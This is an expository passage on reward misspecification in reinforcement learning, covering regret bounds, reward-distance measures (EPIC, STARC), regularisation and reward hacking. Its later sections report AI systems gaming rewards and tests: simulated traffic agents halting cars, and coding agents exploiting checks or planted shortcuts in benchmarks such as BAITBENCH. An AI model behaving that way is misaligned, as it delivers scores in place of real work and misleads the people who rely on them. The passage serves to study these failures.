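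Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the user wants each action taken exactly once. For instance, suppose a vehicle turns left or right at each of two junctions, and the user wants it to end up facing the way it started. Left then right or right then left would work, but two lefts or two rights would leave it facing the opposite way.

Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second. The two acceptable routes earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, and the unacceptable ones earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. The two pairs have the same total, so the acceptable routes can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. This remains true if the second turn is discounted or the acceptable routes have different values.

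A user who needs only one good route might not mind a reward that produces it without expressing what makes it acceptable. She could give 1 point for a left at the first junction, 1 for a right at the second and nothing for the other turns, and the vehicle would go left and then right. But if roadworks closed the left turn, the vehicle would have to go right at the first junction, and it would then go right again to earn the second point, whether or not that route was acceptable.

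To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of tasks with one shrank as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble what people want, so these results are weak evidence of how often a real user would run into the problem.

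They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs an exact model of the environment and a full list of the acceptable policies. A network of 20 junctions with five actions at each has about 95 trillion policies, which means few users could supply the list.

### Enlarging the state

Bowling and colleagues reply that preferences like these violate their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, an earlier step may shrink the gap between two futures or leave it unchanged, but it may not reverse which is better. Here the first turn does reverse the order, since a right turn is better after a left and worse after a right.

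The remedy is to include the first turn in the state. The second junction then becomes two states, one for a vehicle that has just turned left and one for a vehicle that has just turned right. With this change, an ordinary reward of one point for turning the opposite way expresses the task exactly.

The number of states grows quickly with the amount of history that matters. Tulli and colleagues add a yes-or-no marker for each subgoal to record whether the machine has visited it, and each marker doubles that number. With ten subgoals, a grid of 144 cells becomes a problem with 147,456 states. Abel and colleagues cite this kind of growth as one reason for studying rewards that ignore history.

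Some methods limit this growth by storing only what the reward needs. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, small devices with enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one. *Rewarding Behaviors* gives an algorithm that automatically builds the extra states from rewards written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. Someone still has to realise that the order matters and write the formula.

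Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of fixed policies, some set of rewards can characterise it. In the junction problem, one reward could count left turns and another right turns, with a minimum of one for each. The planner then has no single number to maximise. Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra expressiveness always requires giving up at least one of their axioms.

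A larger state does not help with every example. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the user accepts only a policy that would take a certain action in a state the machine never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical events, so no reward for events can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that goals concern outcomes. That assumption is reasonable for a supervisor who cares only about what happens to the convoy, but less so for one reviewing the vehicle's contingency plans.

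Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating a reward as notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order. On this account, a user can have a definite intention that ordinary rewards cannot express. Several of the other notations they list, including constraints and temporal logic, can express more than ordinary rewards can.

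### Effort or existence

Many researchers assume that an intended reward exists and is merely hard to write down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They suppose that a person could in principle specify her own preferences given enough time, so any uncertainty about the reward exists because she has not yet done so. They treat uncertainty about how the world behaves separately.

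There is a good case for assuming that an intended reward exists. A supervisor who cannot say today how much delay she would accept to avoid a capture might be able to say so after considering enough examples, and Bowling and colleagues' procedure could turn consistent answers into a reward. The assumption also lets researchers measure regret and valuation error, which are undefined without an intended reward.

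This resolves the switch problem as an argument about whether a correct reward exists. A user with enough time could attach her reward to the end states, where it would be right in both models. If she rewarded the switches instead, she would be mistaken about the world, which Marklund and colleagues' framework allows for. But thinking harder about her preferences would not correct that mistake, and she would still get the wrong result. Mechergui and Sreedharan's practical advice, to read a reward in light of what its author believed, therefore still applies.

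The designer can also solve the junction problem with more effort if she is able to enlarge the state. If the states are fixed because the machine has no spare memory or sensors, the limit remains however long she works on the reward.

Hard limits on risk are a more serious problem. A supervisor can write an exact limit, such as "at most a 5% chance of capture", in a few seconds, but no reward is equivalent to it because it violates the independence axiom. More time or memory would not change that. Marklund and colleagues rule out such limits by assuming that a reward and a discount factor represent the designer's preferences. A defender of this assumption could answer that the supervisor would give up the limit once she saw that it made her choice of road depend on whether a coin toss might cancel the trip. But she might instead decide that the limit matters more to her than the axiom.

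The assumption also requires her to have a preference to specify. Abel and Ho cite the game theorist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 against the axiom that a person can compare any two options. If the supervisor has never considered how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth, extra time may lead her to form a new preference, which may depend on the examples she happens to consider first. In that case, there would be no intended penalty for the planner to match when the vehicle sets out.

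## Disputed point: does a small reward error mean a small loss?

If an intended reward exists and the stated reward never differs from it by more than a small amount, ε, at any step, the loss has an upper limit that takes a few lines to derive.

### The reassuring bound

A policy's valuation error is the sum of the gaps between the two rewards, with later gaps discounted. If no gap is larger than ε, the size of the valuation error is at most:

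ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

By the identity that links regret to valuation error, the loss is greatest when the stated reward overvalues the chosen policy by ε/(1 − γ), undervalues the best policy by the same amount, and makes the two look equally good. Therefore:

Regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each policy's value can be wrong by at most 10, and the regret can be at most 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the planner loses at most a fifth of it. The regret can reach this limit. Suppose the planner must choose between two endless loops, worth 0.6 and 0.4 per step to the user, and the stated reward gives both 0.5. The planner may pick the worse loop and lose 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 20.

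*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the same two-step argument for planners whose transition model may also be wrong. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bound on the error in a fixed policy's value, using 525 simulated cases with errors in both the reward and the transition model. The bound held in every case, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual value error. In a few cases the value error came within 0.1% of the bound, so a general guarantee can't be much lower.

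The guarantee is of little use when the reward for one rare event is badly wrong, because ε is the largest gap between the two rewards anywhere. The two escort rewards are the same for steps and exits but differ by 900 for capture. Since a trip can include at most one capture, the same argument shows that the regret is at most 1,800, but the actual regret is 48.

Using the average gap instead would give a much smaller number but no guarantee. Suppose a tester compares the two rewards on logs from a quiet network, where the pursuer catches the vehicle once in 1,000 trips of 60 steps. The average gap is 900/60,000, or 0.015 per step. Yet planning with the same reward makes the vehicle take the wrong road in the riskier network.

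A more useful limit on the loss considers how often each policy encounters the error. The fast road leads to eight more captures per hundred trips than the slow one, so a gap of 900 can cause a loss of at most 0.08 × 900 = 72. With a gap of only 11, the loss would be at most 0.88, even if the error made the vehicle change roads.

### Rewards that yield the same best policy

Some large differences between rewards have no effect on the plan. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two rewards as equivalent if one can be turned into the other by this formula:

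r₂(s, a, s′) = λ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and λ is any positive number, which only changes the reward's scale. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Adding the last two terms is called potential-based shaping, and designers use it to guide a program while it learns.

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the added terms cancel. Suppose a designer gives the escort vehicle 500 points for entering a junction and deducts 500 when it leaves. Without discounting, every completed trip earns the same total as before. The new reward differs from the old one by 500 at some steps, so the ε bound allows a large regret, but the actual regret is zero. With discounting, the bonus on entry is 500γ, which offsets the later deduction.

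Scaling and shaping preserve the best policies in every environment. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) includes another change, redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, which is harmless only in a particular environment. For example, if a stretch of road carries a 10% risk of capture, a penalty of 1,000 for capture is equivalent on average to a flat penalty of 100 for using the road. If the risk falls to 2%, the equivalent flat penalty is 20. *STARC* cites a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if they differ by scaling, shaping and redistribution.

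If the user cares only about the plan, the stated reward therefore has to match the intended one only up to these changes. Forecasting the return requires a closer match, because doubling every reward doubles the forecast.

Two reward functions can also be numerically close but rank actions in opposite orders. For example, if one gives 0.01 for turning left and −0.01 for turning right, and the other does the reverse, they differ by only 0.02 for each turn. The ε bound still holds because the possible loss is also small in those units, but the units are arbitrary.

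Engineers often train a policy on the stated reward and watch what it does, rather than comparing rewards directly. Gleave and colleagues point out that this can miss errors. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the machine's reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The machine still goes to A, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the machine goes to C, the user's last choice.

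### EPIC and STARC

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between rewards that ignores scaling and shaping. They call it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. If a designer adds a potential to some state, the first term and the averages change by opposite amounts, so the standard form stays the same. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

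Nobody has to train a policy to compute this distance, and it comes with a guarantee:

Regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖r*‖ · D_EPIC/(1 − γ)

‖r*‖ measures the overall size of the intended reward. K is large if either reward's best policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. Even with uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a network of 20 junctions with five actions at each, that is 2,000. At γ = 0.99, the bound would then be 3.2 million times the distance times ‖r*‖. In practice, the guarantee establishes little more than that regret disappears as the distance approaches zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts the proof to a distance designed for data that include few of the possible transitions.

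Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between reward functions. A STARC distance uses the environment's transition probabilities to remove the effects of both shaping and redistribution from each reward. It then divides each reward by its overall size and measures how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

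The STARC distance between the stated and intended rewards gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. Suppose the stated reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A. The intended return lost by switching from A to B, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst returns available, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

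Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC does not bound worst-case regret as they define it, because it limits regret only relative to the size of the reward function. That size may be enormous even when the machine's choices hardly affect its return. Suppose two rewards agree on a penalty of 1,000 for driving off a bridge that the vehicle can't reach, but disagree by one point about whether to turn left or right. EPIC counts the penalty, so the rewards are almost perfectly correlated and the distance between them is close to zero. But a vehicle that follows the wrong reward turns the wrong way and loses everything its choice could have gained.

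In the escort problem, whether the regret of 48 looks small depends on what it is compared with. It is less than 5% of the intended capture penalty of 1,000, but it is also the whole difference between the best and worst available routes, which are worth 18 and −30.

Gleave and colleagues wanted EPIC to be a distance that would still apply if the environment changed. The vehicle, for example, might someday work in a city where it can reach the bridge. They also show that no such distance can put a lower limit on regret in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the machine does, all policies are equally good and even the worst reward causes no regret.

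STARC's guarantee covers every pair of policies, so it can also be stricter than a user needs. Suppose the vehicle can take the fast road, take the slow road or stay at home, and distance is measured with a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2. With an intended penalty of 1,000, the distance is 1.75 for a stated penalty of 100. It is 1.51 for stated penalties of both 399 and 401, although the vehicle takes the wrong road at 399 but not at 401. The distance is still large at 401 because the planner ranks the fast road above staying at home, and the supervisor does not. If roadworks closed the slow road, she would lose 30 points because of that disagreement.

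Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. Regret had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC and 0.856 with a comparable version of STARC. In a simulated robot arm task with continuous movement, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimates put four altered rewards in the expected order, but a reward that had only been reshaped got an estimate of about 0.9 when its true distance was zero. In large problems, the estimates can therefore help to rank candidate rewards, but a single estimate is hard to interpret. Computing either distance also requires the intended reward, which is seldom available outside a benchmark.

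### When low average error allows large regret

Engineers who train a reward function on human judgements usually check its average error on test data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a low average error guarantees low regret. It measures error as a share of the intended reward's range, and regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

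Their first result is reassuring. If the data give every combination of state and action some probability, then a sufficiently low average error keeps regret below any limit, L, that the designer chooses. An online summary by the paper's first author, Lukas Fluri, gives the condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns/range of rewards) · D_min · L

D_min is the probability of the rarest combination in the data. It appears because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare combination is large. If a combination makes up a share p of the data and the average error is ε, the error on that combination can be as large as ε/p.

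The first two factors multiply to at most 0.71. If the rarest combination makes up a millionth of the data and the designer will accept a regret of 10%, the average error must be below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range. The condition is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

The second result is that, at any fixed error level ε, some realistic data distributions permit large regret. Fluri and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch. To construct one, they take a bad policy whose states and actions together make up less than ε of the data. A learned reward can give this policy the highest score and still keep its average error within the limit, because it matches the intended reward everywhere else.

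Suppose the escort network has a third road, through a ravine, which accounts for 0.5% of the logged data. Because the ravine is so rare in the data, a learned reward that wrongly rates it as highly as an exit could pass a test that allows an average error of 1%. A planner optimising that reward would then send every convoy through the ravine, where the error determines almost all of the outcome.

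Fluri gives the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. It could give a harmful answer in many styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and some of these styles will hardly appear in the training data. The learned reward can rate one of them highly with almost no effect on its average error. Collecting different data may not help if there are enough such styles. For example, if the error limit is 1% and 100 bad policies have no states or actions in common, at least one of those policies must make up 1% of the data or less.

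Fluri's results don't contradict the ε/(1 − γ) bound, which limits the largest gap instead of the average. They are also worst-case results, proving that a dangerous reward could pass the test but not that ordinary training would produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and describes the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

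*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also finds that the loss depends on error and coverage together. For any learning method, some intended reward forces a loss (regret) of order √(Cε), where ε is the error that remains even in the best reward the method can represent, and C measures how poorly the data cover the choices that matter. In that worst case, quadrupling C would double the loss at the same error.

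### What regularisation repairs

One remedy is regularisation, which penalises a policy for departing from a trusted reference policy. The methods that Liu and colleagues compared do this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, usually does it by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the reference policy's.

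Fluri and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy leaves room for improvement, a small enough error guarantees that the regularised policy has less regret than the reference. The error may again have to be impractically small. Errors above that level, even if small, can still lead to high regret if the reference policy seldom gives certain bad answers.

The penalty is finite, so it does not rule these answers out. If the reference policy gives an answer once in a million times, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence from the reference of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this subtracts only 1.38 points of reward. If the learned reward overrates the answer by more than that relative to better answers, the answer can still score highest.

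*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) deals with rewards whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain useless answer once in a billion times, and the learned reward overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.15, but its average score rises by 100. According to the paper, bounding the reward or ensuring that its extreme values are rare enough prevents this failure. The paper adds that training may not reach such a policy even when one exists.

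The effect of a penalty also depends on what it measures. A vehicle that turns differently at the first junction has changed few of its actions, but it may spend the rest of the trip in places the reference policy never visits. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties on changes in actions with penalties on changes in occupancy frequencies. In simulations of blood glucose control and pandemic response, the action penalties never produced a policy that beat the reference on the intended reward. The paper found that penalising changes in occupancy, measured by χ² divergence, could prevent this kind of failure.

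Another approach is to update the reward function as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a program that retrains its reward function from time to time, giving more weight to examples that resemble what the current policy does. This improved results in text summarisation and chatbot training. Reweighting makes better use of existing human judgements, but it can't supply judgements about answers nobody has rated.

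### Errors that do no harm, or help

The discussion so far has assumed that the planner or learner finds the best policy for its reward. Real training is gradual, and this can change which errors matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the paper's simplest setting, an output becomes more likely if it scores above the policy's current average, and the change is larger if the policy already produces it often.

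Two kinds of error are therefore usually harmless. If the reward for an output is too high or too low but still below the starting average, the policy will generally move away from that output anyway, which matters only if the output was the best one. An error on an output that the policy almost never produces also has little effect, because that output is rarely reinforced.

The second finding seems to conflict with Fluri and colleagues, who see rare outputs as the main danger. The two results differ because Fluri and colleagues assume that the policy ends up optimal for the learned reward, while Shang and colleagues prove their result for a limited amount of training. Their result requires the output's initial probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as training continues. In a simple version of their model, each extra unit of training time divides this threshold by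 about 22,000. More training, like stronger planning, can therefore make a previously harmless error matter.

Some reward errors even help a policy learn. In one experiment, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the policy was initially more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one. When Shang and colleagues trained it on the correct rewards, it soon produced the mediocre output almost all the time and then stalled. When they wrongly gave the mediocre output −1, the policy learned to produce the best output without stalling at the mediocre one first. They prove that the error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

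They found a similar effect in a language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When the model was already much better at one constraint, giving half marks for meeting just one could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at first, both schemes tended to work. Exceptions included cases where half marks worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

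These benefits come from imperfect optimisation. A planner that finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives would have no regret when given the intended reward, so an error could not improve its plan. The proofs also assume only one input and a policy much simpler than a neural network.

Shang and colleagues used their categories to improve on ranking accuracy, which is how often a reward function prefers the same answer as a person. Their version counts only the errors that look harmful, so it ignores mistakes about answers that score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 learned rewards each and measured the improvement with a separate reward model that stood in for the intended reward. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ranking accuracy did, but it was still a weak guide, since its correlation with improvement stayed below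 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### Reward errors and transition errors over time

A reward error adds up over a long plan, but a transition error can compound, because a wrong prediction at one step makes all later predictions start from the wrong state. Lobel and Parr derive the largest error that either kind can cause in the estimated value of a fixed policy. The next table uses their formula, with rewards between 0 and 1, to compare a reward error of 0.1 per step with a transition model that puts 5% of the probability on the wrong next states.

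| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Largest effect of the reward error | Largest effect of the transition error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 3.1 (31%) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 83 (83%) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 980 (98%) |

As the planner looks further ahead, the effect of the reward error stays at 10% of the highest possible return, while the effect of the transition error can grow to nearly all of it.

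Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, found a similar contrast in an upper bound on regret for planners that predict changes in a network of, for example, roads or software tools. The part of the bound due to reward error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The part due to prediction error grows faster than that if each step magnifies earlier mistakes by more than discounting shrinks them. For example, if mistakes grow by 10% per step and γ is 0.99, planning 50 steps ahead instead of 10 multiplies the reward part by about 4 and the prediction part by about 134.

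Reward functions may also be easier to learn than transition models, since a reward is a single number and a transition model has to predict a whole state. In a simulation by Timor and colleagues, ten times as much data cut the error in the learned reward by about 89% but the error in the learned transitions by only about 22%.

It doesn't follow that reward errors matter less. The comparison assumes small errors of similar size at every step, but the escort reward has a single error of 900. The simulated learner also received correct samples of the reward. Timor and colleagues prove that averaging over more trips removes random noise in a reward but not consistent bias.

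### What would settle the question for a given system

Whether an error is small enough depends on what the user needs from the planner. If she relies on its forecast, the error to measure is the chosen policy's valuation error in the situations that policy visits. If she cares about the plan, checking only those situations is not enough, as the example of the toll on the slow road shows. Someone also has to compare the chosen policy with its rivals in the situations where they differ.

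Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) show in *Not All Errors Matter* that the total error in a transition model can be a poor guide to how well a planner performs with it. They built models of a grid in which a machine had to fetch a key and open a door, with errors either in relevant facts, such as the position of the key, or in irrelevant ones, such as the position of a distracting object. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but planners that used them succeeded 97% and 37% of the time. Across 55 models, the correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant facts. The planner always had the correct reward, so the experiment supports the same conclusion about reward errors only by analogy.

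In the escort problem, the better road depends on whether the penalty for a capture is above or below 400, so the supervisor can check the plan without knowing her exact penalty. If each step took a minute, she would only have to say whether a capture is worse than 400 minutes of delay. Whoever calculates the threshold should use the two roads' capture rates in the network where the vehicle will drive, because logs from the quiet network would make almost any penalty look acceptable.

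Learned rewards are harder to check in this way because there are too many rival policies to list. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise judges a learned reward by the intended value of the policy it produces, rather than by its prediction error on the original data. This requires collecting new judgements of what the optimised policy does and of plausible alternatives to it. If those judgements change the reward, the planner may choose a different policy, and engineers must then measure the error again in the situations the new policy visits.

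## Disputed point: does stronger planning make a reward error worse?

A stronger planner finds policies that score higher on the stated reward, which can help or harm the user. In the escort problem, suppose a weak solver finds only a wasteful 80-step route along the long road. A better solver finds the usual 60-step route, and the best solver also finds the short road.

| Solver | Route found | Expected stated return | Expected intended return |
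|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Long road, 80 steps | 16 | −2 |
| Better | Long road, 60 steps | 36 | 18 |
| Best | Short road, 20 steps | 60 | −30 |

Cutting 20 wasted steps helps the supervisor because the stated and intended rewards penalise delay equally, but switching to the short road harms her because the stated reward sets the penalty for capture too low.

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that reward hacking does more harm as systems become more capable. A reward function compresses everything people care about into one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. For example, a checker may give equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If the fabrication is easier to produce, a program strongly optimised to score well will tend to produce it.

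The rival view is that a more capable system exploits fewer errors because it understands its user better. This can hold only if that understanding affects what the system does, as it does in a language model that follows written instructions or a planner that treats its reward as evidence of what the user wants. A planner that strictly maximises the stated reward could predict perfectly that the supervisor would object to the short road and still take it, because her objection carries no penalty.

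### Experiments on capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the claim. They trained programs on nine wrong rewards in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then scored the programs with the intended rewards. Their main measure of capability was the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

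| Kind of error | Rewards tested | Intended return fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measurement over too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic simulation, the intended reward was for short commutes, but the stated reward was for high average speed. Small networks steered their cars onto the highway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than waiting to join it, but the people in the stopped cars made no progress. The behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size, so the trend among smaller networks did not predict it.

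In the insulin simulation, larger networks did better on the stated reward, which measured the risk to the patient's health, but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their intended reward assumes a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. A patient who cared only about health would have been better off with the larger network.

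Four of the nine rewards did no harm as networks grew. One of them, in Riverraid, rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. More capable programs flew further and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the intended game score. However, the result could depend on how capability is measured. Another Riverraid reward, which penalised jerky movement too lightly, also did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it first raised the intended return and eventually lowered it.

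These programs had no information about what anyone wanted except the reward, so the experiments show what better search can do with a wrong reward but could not have produced evidence for the rival view. Pan and colleagues constructed the nine errors themselves, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real errors become harmful.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy on one reward can make it worse on another. They call two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies such that:

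V̂(π₁) > V̂(π₂) and V*(π₁) < V*(π₂)

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values the three rooms equally. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen.

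Allowing random choices between plans makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose the owner values three plans at 3, 2 and 0, and the stated reward gives them 1, 0 and 0. The stated reward never reverses her order, although it treats the last two plans as equal. A robot that picks the best plan with probability 10% and the worst with probability 90% scores 0.1 on average, which beats the middle plan's 0. But this policy is worth an average of 0.3 to her, while the middle plan is worth 2.

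Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains every policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. This also holds if the set contains only policies that score close to the maximum on the stated reward. Expected return is a weighted sum of occupancy frequencies, so unless the two rewards rank every policy alike or one values them all equally, some small change in behaviour will raise the expected return on one reward and lower it on the other.

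They found that a reward can differ from the intended one and still be unhackable if the set of policies is finite, such as the set of all policies that make no random choices. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy frequencies must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because if a vehicle can only take one of two roads, for example, any reward that distinguishes between them either agrees with the supervisor's preference or reverses it.

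Under the definition, every reversal counts equally, regardless of its size or how likely a planner is to find it. A reversal that loses the owner a hundredth of a point counts as much as one that ruins her house. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their definition arguably too strict. Their theorem shows that almost any wrong reward makes harm possible, but not that a stronger planner will cause it.

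### Tests on language models

More recent experiments use language models, which can read instructions and may understand parts of a task that its scoring rule leaves out. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a specification and visible tests, then scores their programs on hidden tests too. Strong and weak models both did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general ability rose, apparently because stronger models built what the specification called for instead of patching their code for each test separately. Even the strongest models still scored lower on the hidden tests.

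*EvilGenie* (2025) found a similar decline in exploitation among Anthropic's reasoning models as their ability rose. It found no clear trend over time across all models, and could not rule out that exploitation had moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes that shift more plausible, because it found that exploitation became more common as tasks got harder across most of the five models and the games it tested. A strong model may not need to cheat on a task it can easily do honestly, so comparing models on the same tasks can make the stronger ones look more trustworthy than they are.

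Other results are less favourable to the rival view. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measured how often seven agents took them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Five of the seven took the shortcuts more than half the time. Telling the agents to avoid strategies that would not generalise reduced the average rate by only about 6 percentage points. Even if the agents understood this instruction, that was not enough to stop them from taking the shortcuts.

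How a model was trained may matter more than how capable it is. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models trained to reason by reinforcement learning exploited flaws much more often than models given alignment training for public release, whose rates were near zero. Exploitation also rose with task length, most sharply at five steps, when the agents could no longer check their own results.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied model size and reward design together. Larger models exploited the reward less, and so did models trained on a better reward, but the lowest exploitation rate in any combination was 11.9%.

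The reward function may not improve along with the planner, even when both are language models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight learned reward models on choosing between a good answer and one designed to exploit the reward model. Larger models did not reliably do better, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than others with 3 or 8 billion.

### How much information a safe reward needs

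*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, gives the claim its strongest mathematical form. In its model, a planner knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected stated reward. Each policy leads to an outcome, a complete course of events, and the stated and intended rewards depend only on that outcome. The intended reward lies between −1 and 1. The paper examines how much information about the intended reward the stated one must contain for the result to be safe.

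The answer depends on two reference values. "Contemporary value" is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the user. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. "Primordial value" is the best expected result of a fully capable planner that maximises a reward unrelated to what the user wants. Such a planner might rearrange the world in ways people would find disastrous, so Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect primordial value to be far lower than contemporary value. They place a safety threshold, V†, between the two and call anything below it catastrophic.

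An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a planner that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, the theorem is:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ q)

D(v ‖ q) = v · log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) · log₂[(1 − v)/(1 − q)]

I is the mutual information between the two rewards, in bits. Any fixed-length message from which a program could construct the stated reward must be at least I bits long. The reference value q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results it is based on.

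With a threshold of 0.5 and a reference value of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.3 bits. If the highest attainability of any outcome is one in a million, the stated reward must carry at least 2.3 million bits of information about the intended reward.

A simple case shows where these numbers come from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. Suppose also that the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and that in any environment the planner can reach only one group. The designer writes the reward without knowing which group that will be. The planner finds out and brings about the outcome in that group with the highest stated reward.

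If the stated reward gave no information about the intended one, that outcome would have a 1% chance of being safe. Raising the chance to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information per group. The designer has to supply this for all million groups, because knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help identify the safe outcomes in the others.

| Reference value, q | Highest attainability, p | Information needed |
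|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.000001 | One in a million | 9.0 million bits |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |

The 2.3 million bits come to about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so a designer who taught the reward entirely through such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them, which would take a lot of work but is possible.

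Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect much larger figures in practice because real outcomes are so detailed. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome includes every future request, piece of data and log entry. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes. Any exact outcome is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the reward would have to cover perhaps millions or billions of alternatives, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes.

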